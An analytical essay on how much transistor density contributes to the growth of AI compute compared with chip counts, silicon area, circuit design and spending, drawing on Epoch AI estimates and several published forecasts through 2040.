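If transistor density rises by 9 percent a year, it supplies about 9 percent of the current growth in new AI compute. If it rises by 25 percent a year, it supplies about 24 percent. The rest comes from making more chips, putting more silicon in each and getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. Rising spending has paid for most of this. Spending cannot keep rising so fast for long, and density will matter much more once it levels off.

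### AI compute as a product of four factors

A chip's compute is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second, usually given in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). For all AI chips together,

compute = number of chips × silicon area per chip × transistors per unit of area × FLOP/s per transistor

Density is the third factor. Raising it by 20 percent raises compute by 20 percent, provided the other three stay the same.

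Percentages do not divide the credit cleanly among factors that multiply. Suppose the number of chips doubles and density rises by 25 percent. Compute grows 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times, a gain of 150 percent, but the two separate gains add up to only 125 percent. The missing 25 points come from the extra density of the extra chips, so they belong to both factors. Logarithms avoid the overlap, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

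ln 2.5 = ln 2 + ln 1.25, or 0.916 = 0.693 + 0.223

More chips therefore account for 0.693 / 0.916 = 76 percent of the growth, and density for 24 percent. If density grows by a fraction r while compute grows by a factor G,

density's share = ln(1 + r) / ln G

As in the example, the total compute of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures this compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A Google TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Because the measure always uses 8-bit operations, switching to less precise arithmetic does not add to the 2.5-fold growth.

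| Density growth per year | Doubling time | Density's share of growth | Compute growth if density stood still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8 years | 9% | 2.3x a year |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 24% | 2.0x a year |
| 41% | 2 years | 38% | 1.8x a year |

New compute now doubles every nine months. If density stopped rising and nothing else changed, it would still double every ten months in the first row and every twelve months in the second.

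The 25 percent row fits the recent past better. Nvidia's GPUs became about 21 percent denser each year from the H100 to Rubin, partly because designers packed transistors more tightly. The 9 percent row is closer to what TSMC plans for the next few years.

Density accounts for a smaller share of growth when total compute grows faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which would make density's share 8 or 20 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, density's share would be 6 or 15 percent.

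### How the other factors have grown

Performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That figure includes gains from lower precision, so it cannot be combined directly with the 8-bit total. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman kept the number format at 16 bits and found growth of 36 percent a year, a factor of 1.36. Dividing 1.6 by 1.36 leaves a factor of about 1.18 a year for lower precision and tensor cores, which are circuits that specialise in multiplying matrices.

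At a constant format, then, chips improve 1.36 times a year. To reach 2.5, their number has to grow 1.84 times a year.

| Factor | Share if density grows 9% | Share if density grows 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 66% | 66% |
| Density | 9% | 24% |
| Silicon per chip and FLOP/s per transistor | 24% | 9% |

The shares add up to 99 percent because of rounding. Treating lower precision and tensor cores as a separate factor would raise total growth to about 2.9 times a year and reduce density's share to 8 or 21 percent.

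This breakdown is rough because it combines a long-run trend for each chip with a total that starts in 2024. Estimates of the per-chip trend also vary. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew only about 20 percent a year, excluding gains from tensor cores and lower precision.

The factors can look very different in any single year. From the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, quarterly sales in Epoch AI's data grew from about 2.3 million to 2.7 million chips, a factor of 1.2, while the total compute of the chips sold grew by a factor of 2.9. Most of the growth in compute came from better chips, as Nvidia's customers moved from the H100 to Blackwell.

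Nvidia's sales can be split into all four factors. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of units and 8-bit compute, along with the transistor counts and die areas of the H100 and Blackwell. It leaves out the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market.

| Factor | Change, Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.28x | 23% |
| Silicon area per chip | 1.84x | 56% |
| Transistors per mm² | 1.30x | 24% |
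| 8-bit operations per transistor | 0.97x | −2% |
| Total compute | 3.0x | 100% |

More than half of the growth came from putting two dies in a package instead of one. Blackwell has 2.6 times the H100's transistors but only about 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, so better circuits contributed nothing at 8 bits. Some of the new transistors may serve other purposes, such as 4-bit arithmetic, which 8-bit speed doesn't measure.

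Density supplied 24 percent, mainly through changes in Nvidia's chip design. Hardly any of that came from a new process node, because both generations use closely related versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology, which Epoch AI lists as 4N and 4NP. The density of finished AI chips can therefore rise substantially even in a year when foundries make little progress, though there is a limit to how much designers can tighten a layout.

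### Spending and compute per dollar

Total compute is spending on chips multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. From 2023 to 2025, spending grew fivefold and performance per dollar grew 2.35-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 65 percent of the growth in compute and performance per dollar for 35 percent.

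Spending accounted for about 85 percent of the growth in 2024 but 43 percent in 2025, because Blackwell chips greatly improved performance per dollar. The performance measure multiplies each chip's operations by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip does not score higher just by using shorter numbers.

From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), a doubling time of 1.7 years. It grew by only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, and by roughly 100 percent a year after that. Epoch AI had found a doubling time of about 2.5 years for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The recent rate is faster even though density growth has slowed, but a single product generation accounts for most of the difference.

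Cheaper transistors explain little of the improvement, because logic dies account for a small part of what buyers spend on AI chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent about $52 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up about 13 to 14 percent of component costs, or roughly $7 billion. That is less than 4 percent of the $196 billion spent on chips that year.

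Higher density puts more arithmetic into a package that would need memory, assembly, a server and a power supply anyway. In Epoch AI's sales data, a B200, the first Blackwell version, cost $37,000 and an H100 cost $25,000. At those prices, the B200 provided 1.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar. It had 1.33 times as much silicon per dollar and 1.32 times the transistor density, so density accounted for about half of the improvement.

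### What can be repeated

Spending can keep rising only while it remains a small part of the economy. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If it grew by 70 percent a year, it would increase tenfold in 4.3 years. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, use savings or raise money elsewhere.

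AI companies can also get more wafers by outbidding other customers. AI chips used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025, because phones, computers and networking equipment use the same nodes. Buying all of these wafers could give AI companies a one-time increase in supply of about eightfold at most.

Slow density growth would exhaust that reserve sooner. Suppose compute grows 2.5 times a year, FLOP/s per transistor rises by 10 percent a year and total wafer capacity stays the same. If density doubles every eight years, AI chips need 2.1 times as much silicon each year as the year before, and the reserve lasts 2.9 years. If density doubles every two years, they need 1.6 times as much, and the reserve lasts 4.5 years. New factories would extend both periods.

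Advanced packaging limited the supply of AI chips before wafer production did. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, places logic dies and stacks of fast memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI uses outside estimates that CoWoS capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoints of these ranges, capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. It can keep growing as long as customers pay for new factories.

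As packaging became easier to get, memory became the main bottleneck. The four large designers bought almost the entire supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. It also expects advanced logic wafers to become a more serious limit as chips such as Rubin move to the 3-nanometre node. A 20 percent density gain would then be worth as much as 20 percent more wafers, which would matter more than the money saved on dies.

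Memory also limits how much of a chip's peak speed programs can use. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled only about every four years. Faster memory and faster links between chips can therefore add useful capacity without adding FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, a difference that the product of four factors does not include.

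Doubling the silicon in each GPU again would take four dies per package. Designers could instead sell more packages, but each would need its own memory and assembly.

Lower precision is the source of speed gains closest to running out. AI chips once used 32 bits for each number and now often use 8 or 4. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 gives about an eightfold gain. Epoch AI concluded that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and models may lose too much accuracy well before 1 bit.

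Tensor cores were also a large one-time gain, but engineers can keep finding smaller improvements in circuit design. In the forecast behind the 25 percent figure, such improvements raise FLOP/s per transistor by about 10 percent a year. Over a decade, that would be a 2.6-fold gain, slightly more than density would gain by doubling every eight years. The Blackwell figures at 8 bits don't show this gain, so 10 percent is uncertain even as a long-run average.

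### A forecast that GPUs will stop improving

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that GPUs would stop improving sometime between 2027 and 2035. Its model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 to predict speed from transistor size and the number of cores, which do calculations in parallel. The forecast extends the trends in both until they reach a limit.

Epoch AI's model sets a minimum transistor size, mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Epoch AI describes the lower figure as roughly the size of a silicon atom. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, so the model also sets a minimum number of transistors per core. Epoch AI based that minimum on the lowest number it had seen, about 600,000, and on the 2.4 million typical of the AI GPUs with the fewest transistors per core. In 1,000 simulations, the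 median date was about 2030 for reaching the size limit and about 2033 for reaching the per-core limit. The final GPU speed was between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, without tensor cores.

The weakest part of the model is its measure of transistor size. It uses the number in the node's name, which stopped being a physical length long ago, so the number can reach the size of an atom even if the transistor has not. Imec's A7 node, equivalent to 0.7 nanometres, will still have gates 42 nanometres apart, and imec plans three more nodes after it. Epoch AI checked that node names had shrunk along with the smallest dimension of a transistor, but its data included few GPUs with FinFETs.

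The model also assumed that shrinking would continue at its pace from 2006 to 2021. Density has grown more slowly since 2021, so a real physical limit would come later, after a longer period of small gains. Current plans fit a smooth slowdown better than a sudden stop.

The forecast period begins in 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the prediction is right. Even if it came true for 32-bit arithmetic, it would not mean a plateau for AI, which mostly runs on tensor cores at lower precision. The model left out stacked chips and did not treat die area as a separate factor. Epoch AI reasoned that larger GPUs might be faster without offering more performance per dollar. Blackwell GPUs were faster and also offered more performance per dollar. The B200 sold for about a quarter less per square millimetre of silicon than the H100, though high demand may have inflated the H100's price.

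### Veedrac's case for continued growth

In 2021, Veedrac argued that AI compute had plenty of room to grow. According to Epoch AI's summary, physical limits would still allow transistor density to rise another 20- to 100-fold, depending on whether engineers could stack circuits with little extra space for wiring and power. Veedrac also expected AI performance to improve as transistors shrank. If transistors stopped shrinking, buyers could still spend far more on chips than they did then.

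The argument about spending has held up best. In a review four years later, Veedrac conceded that the original essay should have accounted for how much SRAM would limit density. Veedrac could not reach a verdict on AI performance because improvements in specialised circuits hid any effect of density. An industry roadmap had also delayed wires with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, though Veedrac noted that better layouts had made such fine wires less urgent.

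A high physical limit on density also doesn't mean that density will rise much in the next decade. A 20-fold gain takes 4.3 doublings, and a 100-fold gain takes 6.6. Those gains would take 9 to 13 years if density doubled every two years, but 35 to 53 years if it doubled every eight. Even if Veedrac is right about how far density can rise, AI developers would still have to get most of their compute from other sources for a long time.

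### A forecast that AGI by 2043 was very unlikely

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders gave slowing density growth as one reason for doubt. They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor. They listed ten necessary steps, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4 percent.

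Two of the paper's steps concern hardware. The paper gives a 16 percent chance that such an AI could do one person's work for less than $25 an hour, and a 46 percent chance that chip and power production would grow enough. Together, these steps reduce the final estimate by a factor of almost 14. Even if both were certain, the estimate would be only 5.4 percent, so slow density growth alone cannot explain why it is so low.

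Slower growth means that transistor density rises less than sixfold over the 20 years to 2043, instead of about 1,000-fold. Anyone who expected computing costs to follow density would have good reason to be pessimistic.

So far, computing costs have fallen much faster than they would from density growth alone if density doubled every eight years. Performance per dollar rose 2.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, about as much as density would rise in ten years at that rate. Chip production has also grown quickly, with the equivalent of about 20 million H100s sold by the end of 2025. Both developments are evidence against low estimates for the hardware steps, although two years of rapid growth do not settle what will happen by 2043.

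AI has improved quickly too. In August 2026, 25 percent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had given only a 24 percent chance that both of their software steps would happen: inventing the right algorithms and getting AI to learn faster than people do. If those steps were also certain, their estimate would rise to about 23 percent. The remaining uncertainty is about whether robots will be cheap and whether wars, pandemics, economic depressions or other events will cause delays.

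### Will growth slow when spending does?

Some forecasters expect AI compute to grow much more slowly after about 2028, because spending cannot keep multiplying. Epoch AI made a similar argument in May 2026 about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In one of its examples, they start with 20 percent of the total and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total.

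If compute per dollar grows by 49 percent a year, the whole industry would have to increase its spending 2.7-fold each year to keep quadrupling its compute annually. Two years of that growth would raise annual spending from $1 trillion to more than $7 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

Revenue growth is the best evidence that spending could continue for a while. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter the company was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure every three months. Such growth can justify larger investments, but it would have to extend well beyond one company to support spending of several trillion dollars a year.

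Once spending stops growing, nearly all growth in new compute has to come from better chips. The forecasters disagree about whether chips would keep improving. One argument for a slowdown is that chip sales pay for research into new nodes, and each step has required more research than the last. If sales level off, research budgets would too, and density growth could fall almost to zero.

Others reply that phones and other products would still help pay for new nodes. These products accounted for most advanced wafers in 2025, although their share will fall as AI's grows. Research also takes years to reach customers (five to seven at TSMC), so money from the 2020s boom could still support new nodes well into the 2030s.

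Recent evidence does not settle the dispute. Spending on AI chips grew fivefold from 2023 to 2025, yet TSMC did not promise larger density gains for its next nodes. This suggests that extra spending does not speed up density growth much in the short run. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if spending stopped growing, because companies may need rising budgets just to keep making small gains.

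### If spending stays flat from 2030

If the world spends the same inflation-adjusted amount on AI chips every year from 2030 to 2040, the compute bought each year can grow only if each dollar buys more. At a constant price per square millimetre of finished chip, compute per dollar grows as fast as transistor density multiplied by FLOP/s per transistor.

The table's first column of results shows the effect of density growth alone. The next column adds a 10 percent annual gain in FLOP/s per transistor, and the last also includes an assumed 5 percent annual rise in the price per square millimetre. Number formats stay the same throughout.

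| Density doubles every | Density alone | With better circuits | With better circuits and rising prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32x | 83x | 51x |
| 3 years | 10x | 26x | 16x |
| 8 years | 2.4x | 6.2x | 3.8x |

In the middle case, slow density growth leaves buyers in 2040 with less than a thirteenth of the compute per dollar they would have had if density doubled every two years. Density growth would also supply almost half of the remaining growth, compared with about 9 percent of growth today. Its share would rise because other sources of growth would shrink, while density would still contribute the same 9 percent a year.

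One forecaster expects compute per dollar to grow about 1.4 times a year until 2045, or about 29-fold in ten years. The forecaster assumes that speed per unit of area grows by 25 percent a year, that manufacturing becomes steadily cheaper, and that competition eventually reduces Nvidia's margin enough to cut its chip prices to a quarter of their current level. Another participant in the same discussion objected that the margin is only about 25 percent of the cost of a data centre. Eliminating the margin would be a one-time gain that let each dollar spent on data centres buy only 1.33 times as much.

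The stock of compute would still grow if spending were flat, because companies would keep adding chips. Suppose chips last five years, circuits improve as in the middle column, and new compute grows 2.5-fold a year until 2030, after which spending is flat. From 2030 to 2040, the installed total would grow about 13-fold if density doubled every eight years, 46-fold if it doubled every three years and 125-fold if it doubled every two. If new compute instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year until 2040, the total would grow more than 9,000-fold. The end of rapid spending growth would therefore reduce compute far more than slow density growth would.

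If density growth depends on rising chip sales, the effect would probably appear late in the 2030s. Suppose density keeps doubling every eight years until 2036, six years after spending levels off, and then stops growing. If circuit design still adds 10 percent a year and prices stay constant, compute per dollar would grow 4.4-fold between 2030 and 2040, instead of 6.2-fold. After 2036, only circuit design would raise compute per dollar, which would then take more than seven years to double.
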